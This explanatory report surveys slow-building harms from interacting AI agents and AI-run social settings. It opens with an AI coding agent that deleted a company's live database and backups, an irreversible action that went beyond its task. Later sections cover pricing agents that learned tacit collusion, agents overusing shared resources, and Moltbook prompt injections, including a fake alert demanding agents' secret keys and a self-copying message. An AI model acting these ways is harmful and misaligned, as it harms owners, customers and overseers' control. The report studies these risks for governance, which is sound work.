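# Governing Harms That Emerge Slowly from Interacting AI Agents and AI-Mediated Social Systems

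## What slow-surfacing harms are and who is meant to notice them

Slow-surfacing harms from artificial intelligence build up gradually and become visible only in aggregate or after a delay. They arise when many AI systems act on one another, or when large numbers of people use AI-driven services day after day. Usually no one can point to a moment when something went wrong. Many of the methods for keeping AI safe, from pre-release tests to incident reports, deal with single outputs and single events.

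In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car-rental firms. Jacobs reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credentials problem during a routine task and tried to fix it with one call to Railway, the company's cloud host. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the newer backups, which were on the same storage volume. Staff restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding bookings from payment histories and emails. The date of the harm, the company that suffered it and the command that caused it could all be identified.

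A person may ask an assistant what to write to a partner, send the answer and come back for the next line. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found clusters of such conversations in an automated analysis of 1.5 million exchanges on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The assistant supplied word-for-word romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to pass them on almost unchanged, 50 to 100 times or more in one conversation. No single message does obvious damage, so if the person slowly becomes unable to manage without the assistant, there is no specific event to report.

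The study could not settle whether people do become dependent in this way. Sharma and colleagues read single transcripts, so they measured the *potential* of a conversation to distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The severe form of the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That is rare, but a rate of one in a thousand would still mean 100,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

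### The basic terms

The system that deleted the PocketOS database was an *AI agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools or accounts with limited human direction. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form an *agent network*, and they often have different owners. For example, the pricing bots of rival shops form an agent network even if they never exchange messages. A *social AI environment* is a setting for social contact that AI systems run or take part in, such as a companion app, a feed with many AI accounts or a forum for agents.

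Both settings can produce *emergent behaviour*, a system-wide pattern that arises from interaction and that nobody can find by examining one part alone. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper on regulation, argues that discrimination, exclusion and market distortion often arise this way. The model, the data practices, the institution's incentives and the users' behaviour may each look unobjectionable but cause harm in combination. Paz argues from complex systems theory and does not measure how often this happens.

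An *incident* is a distinct event in which an AI system caused harm or contributed to it, though laws and databases define the term differently. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If Railway's software had refused the agent's request, PocketOS would have had a near miss. A *standing condition* is a situation that does harm continuously, with no event to mark its start. An example is a screening model that marks down one group of job applicants every working day.

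*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as users, conversations or transactions, and is the denominator of a harm rate. Sharma and colleagues could state a rate because they knew how many conversations they had searched. News stories about chatbots that went wrong don't come with a measure of exposure, so readers cannot tell from them whether the problem is common or growing.

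Events and conditions often occur together. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* lists three conditions that existed at PocketOS before the nine-second deletion: an access token meant for a narrow job that gave access to almost everything, no confirmation step before a destructive command, and backups stored on the same volume as the live data. These conditions were hazards, since they did no harm until the agent acted, but anyone who looked only at the agent's mistake would have missed them.

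### Why such harms are hard to see

The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) draws on research into social media and argues that gradual harms escape attention because they are hard to see, hard to attribute with certainty and hard to measure.

Slow-surfacing harms are hard to notice partly because they leave investigators little to examine. Someone can copy a dangerous answer, send it to the developer and try to reproduce it, but a slow fall in a user's confidence or willingness to consider another view leaves no comparable record. Li and colleagues imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no content rule. Any problem lies in the whole series of replies, so a reviewer who samples only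 one will miss it. Users cannot be relied on to report the problem either. In the feedback that Claude.ai users submitted, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential drew more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, so a monitoring system based on complaints would count them as successes.

Attributing these harms to AI is hard because people bring their own beliefs, needs and relationships to AI systems. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be adding to the isolation, the isolation may be driving the use, or both. Li and colleagues cite a four-week randomised study of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues that had this problem. The assigned conditions, such as the mode of interaction and the type of conversation, had no significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse,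 but because the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, the study cannot show whether heavier use led to worse outcomes or the other way round. The same difficulty arises in institutions, where a skewed pattern of decisions may come from AI recommendations, the organisation's own habits or both.

Finally, measuring slow-surfacing harms requires choices that a test of single outputs avoids. A researcher has to choose an outcome, a period, a baseline and how large a change is worth worrying about. Averages can mislead. If one user in ten becomes nine points lonelier on some scale while the other nine each become one point less lonely, the average change is zero. One study that Li and colleagues cite found that the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and close to zero for the rest. Splitting the data into subgroups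 helps reveal such differences, but careless splitting also produces false findings of harm.

None of this shows that harm is occurring. Li and colleagues treat low visibility as evidence of neither harm nor safety. They warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its replies contained nothing unacceptable. They also do not treat repeated use as harmful in itself, since repetition can teach, good advice is supposed to change people's minds, and studies of AI companions report short-term reductions in loneliness. Anyone who alleges harm has to name an adverse outcome and then examine its connection to AI use.

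### Whether small harms can add up to a catastrophe

How much this blind spot matters depends on how bad accumulated harms can get. Several philosophers and AI researchers think they could be catastrophic, though they disagree about how that would happen, and their case so far rests more on arguments and scenarios than on data.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with the more familiar scenario of a superintelligent system causing disaster in one decisive event. She uses systems analysis to explain how a local disturbance could spread through connected economic, political and military systems, combine with disturbances from elsewhere, grow through feedback and push the whole system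 past a threshold. Her thought experiment is set in 2040, though she makes no prediction about timing. In it, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and the erosion of rights have each done damage that looked survivable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, markets crash, and years of accumulated distrust prevent a common response. She compares this process to the buildup of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

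*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes harm that needs no trigger. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people control them deliberately, through votes and purchases, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. The second reason is easy to overlook because that need has always been there. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, income stops flowing mainly to workers, and their power as consumers shrinks. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Those who resist the change lose out to competitors who do not.

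No one in this story needs to intend the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the same process as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational for the people who make them. Growth figures might look excellent throughout, so the usual measures of national success would not show the loss. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for the worst outcome. Dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment, and disempowerment becomes permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to regain their influence.

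In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Bales supports by arguing that some harms damage society's capacity to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. A run of emergencies can use up money and staff, as Covid did in the United Kingdom. Wealthy people who can pay to avoid the harms have less reason to fix them, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the harms are. Bales claims only that such a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately leaves most beneficial effects out of his model, including the chance that a dramatic accident would prompt careful regulation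 that also reduces other harms.

The main doubt about all these arguments is that if harms grow gradually, people ought to feel them and pull back before they become extreme. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises this objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues. In their scenarios, he argues, feedback only reinforces the danger, and society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies do resist, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI in its industry in 2023. Jedlička also doubts that any outcome would be "global and permanent" when the European Union, China and the United States govern AI so differently.

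The charge is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries but claims that the capacity for self-correction wears down as the damage mounts. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure on one system spills into the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and opinion, which weakens the tools that might have protected human work. Still, organised resistance gets little space in either paper, and Jedlička is right to call that a large gap. He does not promise a gentle correction, since he expects the conflict over AI to be a major disruption in itself.

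Jedlička's historical cases have a weakness when applied to slow-surfacing harm. The machine-breakers could see the machines they opposed, but a population that trusts its own judgement a little less each year has nothing so obvious to resist, and the correction he expects needs some signal to trigger it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. Much of the dispute about self-correction therefore depends on whether anyone is measuring these gradual changes.

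### Who oversees what

Developers have little reason to measure these harms themselves because, as the legal scholar Noam Kolt observes, they do not bear the diffuse harms that their systems cause to society. The task falls largely to public bodies, each of which is responsible for part of it.

| Body | What it oversees | What it is well placed to see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Providers of general-purpose AI models, under the EU's AI Act | Risks that travel with one model into many products |
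| National market-surveillance authorities in EU member states | AI systems on their national markets, under the same Act | Faults in particular products, above all high-risk ones |
| US state offices, such as California's Office of Emergency Services and an office within New York's Department of Financial Services | Developers of the most powerful models, under state law | Serious safety events that developers report |
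| AI security institutes, such as those of the United Kingdom and the United States (where the name is Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | No one, in the legal sense: they test models and do research, largely by agreement with developers | Capabilities and behaviour under test, often before release |
| Competition authorities | Collusion, mergers and market power | Prices and market shares across a whole sector |
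| Financial regulators | Banks, trading firms and markets | Transactions, and strain that builds up across many firms |
| Consumer-protection agencies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Complaints, and company documents that they can demand |
| Online-safety regulators, such as Ofcom in the United Kingdom | Platforms' duties towards their users | The design of services, and platforms' own risk assessments |

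Kasirzadeh thinks accumulative risk calls for something like a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data about emerging patterns, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. She also warns that separate frameworks for separate kinds of risk leave gaps where harm can build up unnoticed. In Europe, this might happen to the person who lets an assistant write every message. The AI Office can question the model's provider, a market-surveillance authority can examine the product if the AI Act's rules cover it, and a consumer agency can look at how the company sold it. Each could find that its own rules had been followed while the person's dependence kept growing.

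## How harm builds up when AI agents interact

Agents that each do their job well can still produce a bad result together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated traffic. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which drivers move left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both specialised models followed their own rules, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

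Hammond and colleagues call it *miscoordination* when agents want the same thing but fail to achieve it. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. *Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition, such as between rival shops.

The same report lists seven risk factors that make such failures more likely, largely regardless of what the agents are trying to do. Agents may hold different information or be unable to make credible promises. Training and market competition may favour aggressive or deceptive behaviour. Networks can spread faults, and systems that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops. A group may gain abilities or goals that none of its members has. Groups also give attackers more points to target.

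The list shows what could go wrong but doesn't include how often it does. Only three of the report's thirteen case studies are historical, and one of those, the 2010 Flash Crash on US stock markets, was over within the day. The gradual harm with the best evidence is the price increases that can follow when competing firms let software set their prices.

### How a pricing algorithm learns to punish price cuts

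Firms collude *tacitly* when they keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Each firm keeps its price high because it expects rivals to answer a cut with cuts of their own. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would learn to collude this way by themselves.

In the main experiment, two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, each firm picks one of 15 prices, and customers respond. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. The demand formula implies that each firm earns about 0.22 per period if both charge that price, and about 0.34 if both charge the monopoly price of about 1.92. If one firm drops to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92, it earns about 0.41 and the rival earns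 about 0.20.

A price cut therefore brings in an extra 0.07 straight away. If the rival responds with even one period of competitive pricing, the firm that cut its price loses about 0.11 in that period. A firm that expects this response and cares about the future does better to leave its price alone.

The programs began with no such expectation. They used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of estimates. Each row of the table is a situation, here the two prices charged in the previous period, and each column is a price the firm could charge now. With 15 prices per firm there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program updates one cell:

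Q(s, a) becomes (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price charged, π is the profit just earned, and s′ is the new situation. The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ, set at 0.95, is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. The last term is the highest estimate in the new situation's row, and it feeds the consequences of a price cut back into the estimate for making that cut.

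The programs choose prices at random early on, then experiment less over time. Suppose both prices are high and firm A's program tries a cut. A's profit jumps, so its estimate for cutting goes up. But the situation is now "A low, B high", where firm B earns little by holding its price, and B's table may come to rank a cut higher. Once B cuts, A's profits fall, and so do A's estimates for that situation. The next time A's program tries a cut from a high price, it uses those lower estimates to update its estimate for cutting. After enough repetitions, A's table ranks cutting below keeping the price high.

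The trained programs responded to a price cut with lower prices for a limited time and then gradually returned to the earlier level, although nobody had programmed them to retaliate.

No theorem guarantees that two programs learning at once will settle on stable behavior, so Calvano and colleagues checked whether each session had. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and counted a session as settled when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions settled. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, average profit was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the full range of learning settings. It was lower with more competitors, but three or four firms still colluded substantially.

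High prices alone might only mean that the programs had learned badly. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that make punishment work. When they cut δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits, to 0.35, the profit measure fell to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest extra profits. At one representative setting, about half the sessions ended with each program making the best possible reply to the other. The average loss from imperfect replies was only 0.2%, so a smarter competitor would have gained little by undercutting them.

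### What happened at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used detailed public price data to see what happened to margins, the part of the pump price above wholesale cost. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in a shorter article with the same main title.

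There was no public list of stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour. They looked for abrupt changes in four measures at each station: how often it changed prices in a day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how it responded to crude oil price shocks, and how it responded to local weather shocks. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

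Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect margins. For example, a busy station might be both more profitable and more likely to invest. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, reasoning that headquarters often helps stations pay for new technology. This method assumes that the brand's decision affected a station's margin only through the software.

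Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station had adopted, compared with markets where none had. Hammond and colleagues cite considerably lower estimates from a 2020 version of the study, 9% outside monopoly markets and 28% in markets with two stations.

The pattern across markets is stronger evidence than any one percentage. In the published article, margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in markets of two or three stations they rose only if every station adopted the software. If the software had raised margins just by forecasting demand better, or if brands had raised them for some other reason at the same time, margins should also have risen at stations without rivals.

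After all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software, they also became more likely to cut prices immediately when a rival did, while their response to price rises did not change. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, but a simple price-matching rule would produce the same pattern. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms. The researchers also could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If they did, a shared supplier might have been coordinating their prices, without separate programs having to learn anything about each other.

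### What language-model agents add

Q-learning is slow. At a middle setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changes its prices hourly. Prices began to rise much earlier, but critics doubted that any firm would accept such long and costly training, during which competitors could exploit its program.

Language models are already trained when they enter a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4-based agents into nearly the same market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with the notes it had written the period before. Each was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine, and the agents could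 communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, either of which a manager could write in good faith, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. When the agent was told to avoid actions that undermine profitability, total profits came close to the monopoly maximum. When it was told that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, prices were lower than under the first version.

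To find out why the agents held back from cutting prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change, so the notes influenced its pricing. The notes are probably only part of the explanation, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. Fish and colleagues have since found that their main results hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

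AI agents can collude on supply as well as on price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents choose how much of several products to supply and end up dividing the market between them.

### Whether the results carry over to real markets

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to a general claim that "algorithms collude". It simulated a harsher market, in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper seller gets every customer, and paired seven standard learning methods in every combination. Of the 21 pairings that did not include a method called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices after ten million periods. Two UCB programs facing each other kept prices near the ceiling. PPO, a more modern learning method than Q-learning, moved towards competitive prices even when the products differed,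 as in Calvano and colleagues' market.

Whether language-model agents broke the pattern depended on how Bichler and colleagues set them up. Agents that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and named one price per period could keep prices high, even though undercutting would have won the whole market. Agents that received a summary of past results and chose a range of prices with probabilities every 25 periods drifted towards competition when they faced agents of the same design. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price and the other repeatedly sold just below it, which kept both prices above cost without a stable common price. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could miss these effects.

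Simulated markets are also simpler than real ones. They usually have two sellers and no new entrants, and the sellers can often see each other's prices perfectly. Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues both found similar results with random disturbances and unequal firms, which partly answers some objections. The German petrol market, though, is unusually favourable to collusion because price-disclosure rules let every station follow its rivals closely.

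Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have nevertheless adopted generative AI for pricing, according to Fish and colleagues. They also cite research that found markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though firms with growing markups may simply be more likely to buy new software. Overall, the evidence shows that learning software can raise prices without an agreement between firms, and that this probably happened in some local German fuel markets. It is not enough to estimate how common this is across the economy.

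Even a clear case might not break the law. Clark and Ershov note that most competition statutes focus on communication between firms, so a firm that adopts pricing software on its own commits no violation, even when customers pay more as a result. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) calls agent behaviour of this sort "deviant", meaning that it departs from accepted norms without necessarily being unlawful.

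### Similar models that fail together

Pricing agents do harm by adjusting to one another, but agents can also do harm just by making the same choice at the same time.

If 1,000 trading agents each sell by mistake on one day in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, about ten sell by mistake on a typical day and the market absorbs the sales. If the agents instead all run on one model and read the same data, there may be no mistaken sales for 99 days and 1,000 on the next. Each agent's error rate is 1% in both cases, so a test of any single agent would give the same reassuring result.

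Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of correlation because few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so many agents are likely to be built on the same few. Even models from different developers share much of their training data. A single update or security flaw could affect thousands of agents that appear unrelated.

AI agents can cause harm when many of them make the same sensible choice at once, as well as when they make the same mistake. An assistant that moves its owner's savings to whichever bank pays the best rate helps its owner. But if millions of assistants do this within an hour, a sound bank may lose deposits faster than it can raise cash. Hammond and colleagues say that what they call "hyper-switching" could cause such a bank run.

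The evidence here is much thinner than for pricing and consists mostly of reasoning about how networks behave. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS in Berlin, includes herding by trading agents in an invented scenario about an electricity market. The scenario also includes chaotic market behaviour among agents of different kinds, so using more varied agents might create other problems.

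Herding is only partly a slow harm. Firms come to rely on the same few models gradually, but the resulting damage may arrive in minutes. While that reliance grows, nothing visibly goes wrong, and each firm that chooses the most popular model may be choosing well for itself.

### Shared resources that run out

Small excesses can quickly destroy a shared stock. Suppose a full lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Five boats can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, a fifth more than its sustainable share, the lake holds 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third. The boats' usual monthly catch is now 60 tonnes, so they empty the lake that month.

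Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that put language models in this position. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in three settings: a shared lake, a common pasture, and industry that pollutes a shared environment. The resource survived in only 54% of the best model's runs. According to Hammond and colleagues, one agent's overuse often led others to take more, which sped up the collapse.

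In a second experiment from 2024, Vallinder and Hughes found large differences in cooperation between model families. Agents played a repeated game in which cooperation benefited the group, and later generations could inherit the strategies that had done well. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%.

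Developers have replaced the models used in both experiments several times since, so the 54% figure cannot be read as an estimate for current systems, which might manage a fishery better or worse. Better reasoning would not necessarily help, because a more capable agent may also be quicker to see what it gains by taking more. Whether cooperation is safe also depends on where the agent works. A model that readily holds back for mutual benefit would preserve the lake, but the same restraint between two shops, as in the pricing experiments, would keep prices high.

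Hammond and colleagues give an everyday example of the problem, in which an assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such user is a nuisance, but if most diners had assistants like this, restaurants would look fully booked while half empty, and people who book by telephone would find no tables.

### Errors passed along a chain

Agents also pass work to one another and can lose information at each handover. To measure this loss, Hammond and colleagues took 100 articles from BuzzFeed News and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humor. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the latest version, and GPT-4 marked the answers.

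About 96% of the answers were correct at the start, but by the eighth rewrite fewer than 60% were. If the loss was roughly even, each rewrite kept about 94% of what the previous one had kept. An editor who compared any version with the previous one would see only a small loss, and would have to check the original to find that more than a third of the facts were gone.

The test probably overstates the problem for present-day systems. GPT-3.5 was already old when the experiment was published, and asking a model to be funny encourages it to drop details. The score also counts missing and false facts equally, though false ones usually do more harm. Losses still compound with better models, but more slowly. If each step preserves 99% of the facts, about 60% remain after 50 steps.

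Agents increasingly pass each other instructions as well as information such as news, and an instruction that changes a little at each handover may lead to an action that nobody requested. Errors can also be biased in one direction, so that they add up over many articles instead of partly cancelling out as random errors do. Hammond and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which retelling by language models reinforced gender stereotypes.

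### Norms that harden into unfair treatment

Agents that interact repeatedly can settle into conventions that nobody chose. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Köster and colleagues in which simple learning agents established shared conventions and switched between them, sometimes to the detriment of their own goals. Conventions are often useful because they save agents from working everything out again each time, but they become a problem when they govern how agents treat people who had no say in them.

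Darius and colleagues explore this in a hypothetical social welfare scenario based on current research on intelligent systems. In the scenario, interactions between AI agents lead to *implicit social scoring*, in which people are ranked even though no one has set up a ranking system. The study treats social norms that emerge among agents as the background to this scoring.

In a hypothetical case, a woman misses an appointment at the job centre because she is in hospital, and the job centre's agent marks her file "verify". The housing office's agent asks anyone with that mark for two extra documents. One of hers arrives late, so the housing agent adds a second mark. The benefits agent has learned that files with two marks take longer, so it puts hers at the back of the queue. Each step has a reasonable purpose, but together the marks work as a score that follows her from office to office.

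The convention could then produce its own supporting evidence. Suppose 5% of marked and unmarked files alike contain an error, but the agents check every marked file and only one in five of the others. They would find 50 errors for every 1,000 marked files and 10 for every 1,000 unmarked files. Marked claimants would look five times as error-prone as everyone else, although both groups have the same error rate. An agent that learned from these records would have good statistical grounds to keep checking marked files more often.

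Simulations support only the first part of this account, that agents can form conventions. We do not yet know whether agents in public services do so, or whether this harms people.

### What each mechanism would leave behind

All five mechanisms should leave traces, but most are hard to interpret without a comparison. The petrol study could detect a change because it had price data from before the software arrived and could also look at stations without local rivals, where there was no competition to weaken. The rewriting experiment used the original article as its comparison. An observer who starts looking only after agents have taken over a market or public service may have neither an earlier record nor an unaffected group for comparison.

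| Mechanism | What an observer could measure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit price collusion | Margins that rise after adoption, mainly where all the local rivals adopt; fast matching of price cuts but not of price rises | Higher costs, a simple price-matching policy or an ordinary cartel |
| Herding among similar models | Many separately owned agents making the same choice within a short time; errors that fall on the same days at firms using the same model | A shared and correct response to real news |
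| Depletion of shared resources | Rising use per agent alongside a shrinking stock, longer queues or more cancelled bookings | More users, or a bad season |
| Errors along a chain | The share of the original facts that survives each step; errors that lean the same way across many chains | Deliberate shortening, or corrections to the source |
| Norms that harden | Worse treatment of people with an old mark on file than of similar people without one; equal error rates once staff check files at random | Real differences between the groups that the files do not record |

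## How harm builds up in social settings run or filled by AI

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are officially only allowed to watch. It opened in the last week of January 2026. Several research groups began copying its posts within days, so it has a public record that goes back almost to its first hour. Chatbots and companion apps, which people may talk to for months, matter much more for human welfare, but those conversations are private, so evidence about them is harder to collect.

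### What agents posted on Moltbook

Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an AI agent working on its owner's computer and can give it access to email, files and the web. After the owner installed a file of instructions, the agent periodically fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server and worked through it, reading the feed and sometimes commenting or posting.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected 44,411 posts from the launch to the end of 31 January. Two people labelled 381 of them by topic and harmfulness. GPT-5.2 matched the human labels about 92% of the time on the test posts, and then labelled the rest. It classed 73% of posts as safe and 8% as merely edgy. The others were toxic (10.4%, mostly insults and harassment), manipulative (6.7%) or malicious (1.4%, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords). These labels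 describe the text, not its effects, so anti-human rhetoric counted as manipulative even if nobody acted on it.

About 93% of posts on technology were safe, compared with 40% of posts on politics. Posts about money were the most often malicious, at 6.3%. Agents had created more than 12,000 communities, but one called General drew far more posts, comments and votes than any other leading community. Many of the most upvoted posts came from accounts that declared themselves rulers of the forum or promoted a cryptocurrency. Seven of the ten most upvoted posts were also among the ten most downvoted.

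One account, Hackerclaw, wrote 4,535 nearly identical posts, a tenth of the sample, with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". Moltbook's rules allowed one post every 30 minutes, and at that rate the posts would have taken more than three months.

Jiang and colleagues also found that busier hours had a higher share of harmful posts, with a correlation of 0.77. In the worst hour, on the afternoon of 31 January, two-thirds of posts were toxic, manipulative or malicious. They compare this to a crowd in which individual judgement gives way to the mood of the group.

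The paper's totals are also consistent with a single account causing the correlation. That one hour contained 4,995 of the 8,244 harmful posts in the sample (61%), and without it, the harmful share of all posts drops from 18.6% to about 9%. An account that floods a forum with hostile slogans raises both the number of posts and the harmful share in the same hour, so the correlation could appear even if no other agent reacted. The totals do not show how many of Hackerclaw's posts fell in that hour. Anyone who monitors such a forum would need to count accounts as well as posts to tell whether the harmful posts came from many accounts or just one.

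### Risky instructions and the replies to them

Posts on Moltbook could have effects elsewhere because many of the agents that read them could also open their owners' inboxes or run commands. A *prompt injection* is text written so that an agent treats it as an instruction. Jiang and colleagues reproduce a post that imitated a system alert and told agents to reply with their secret access keys within ten minutes. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an assessment that flagged 506 injection attacks in the first 72 hours. One actor was responsible for most of the injection activity that researchers observed.

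Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, measured how often agents posted instructions and how other agents replied. Of 39,026 posts by 14,490 agents, 18.4% contained language that might prompt a reader to act. The method counted words such as "use", "run" and "should", so a cooking tip would count, and the 18.4% figure does not measure how many posts were dangerous. Replies to these posts were more likely to contain a warning than replies to other posts, and insults were rare in both groups.

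Manik and Wang interpret the warnings as an early form of norm enforcement, which may be too generous. Developers train language models to caution against unsafe commands, so an agent that had never met another agent might give the same warning. Endorsements were also more common than warnings across all the comments. Nobody knows whether any agent carried out the instructions.

Votes did little to discourage harmful posting. Jiang and colleagues saw agents downvote a post that asked them to run an outside command, but a much larger study found no general penalty. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, gathered 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. In the part that they labelled for harmfulness, ten of 30,528 accounts wrote 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative and malicious material. Those ten accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.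 (The study used a different labelling method from Jiang and colleagues, so the overall shares of harmful content in the two studies are not comparable.)

Messages can also instruct agents to copy them. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examines a Moltbook message that told agents to repeat it in all their future posts and to save that rule in memory. Some agents reposted it, but seven synchronised accounts wrote most of the copies, and once they stopped, the other reposts stopped too. Such a message can keep spreading without help only if each copy leads to at least one more on average, and there was no sign that agents were copying it from one another's reposts.

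### The people behind the accounts

All of these studies treat accounts as agents, but many of the accounts may not have been AI agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, an investigation by the cloud-security company Wiz, found that anyone on the internet could access the forum's database. Its records linked 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit registrations or check that an "agent" was an AI system, and a person could post as one with a simple web request. Outsiders could also use the open database to edit existing posts.

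Even a genuine agent might be expressing its owner's wishes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners gave their agents a lot of freedom and others very little, so an agent that posts a manifesto against humanity might be improvising or carrying out its owner's joke.

Early vote counts are also doubtful. The most popular post in Jiang and colleagues' sample had 316,857 upvotes, but no post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' later collection, which was about 30 times as large, had more than 7,858. Moltbook may have removed false votes between the two collections. Whatever the explanation, the early counts are a poor guide to what agents paid attention to.

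Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to separate human influence from independent activity. An agent that follows its checklist should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who orders a post interrupts that pattern. The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

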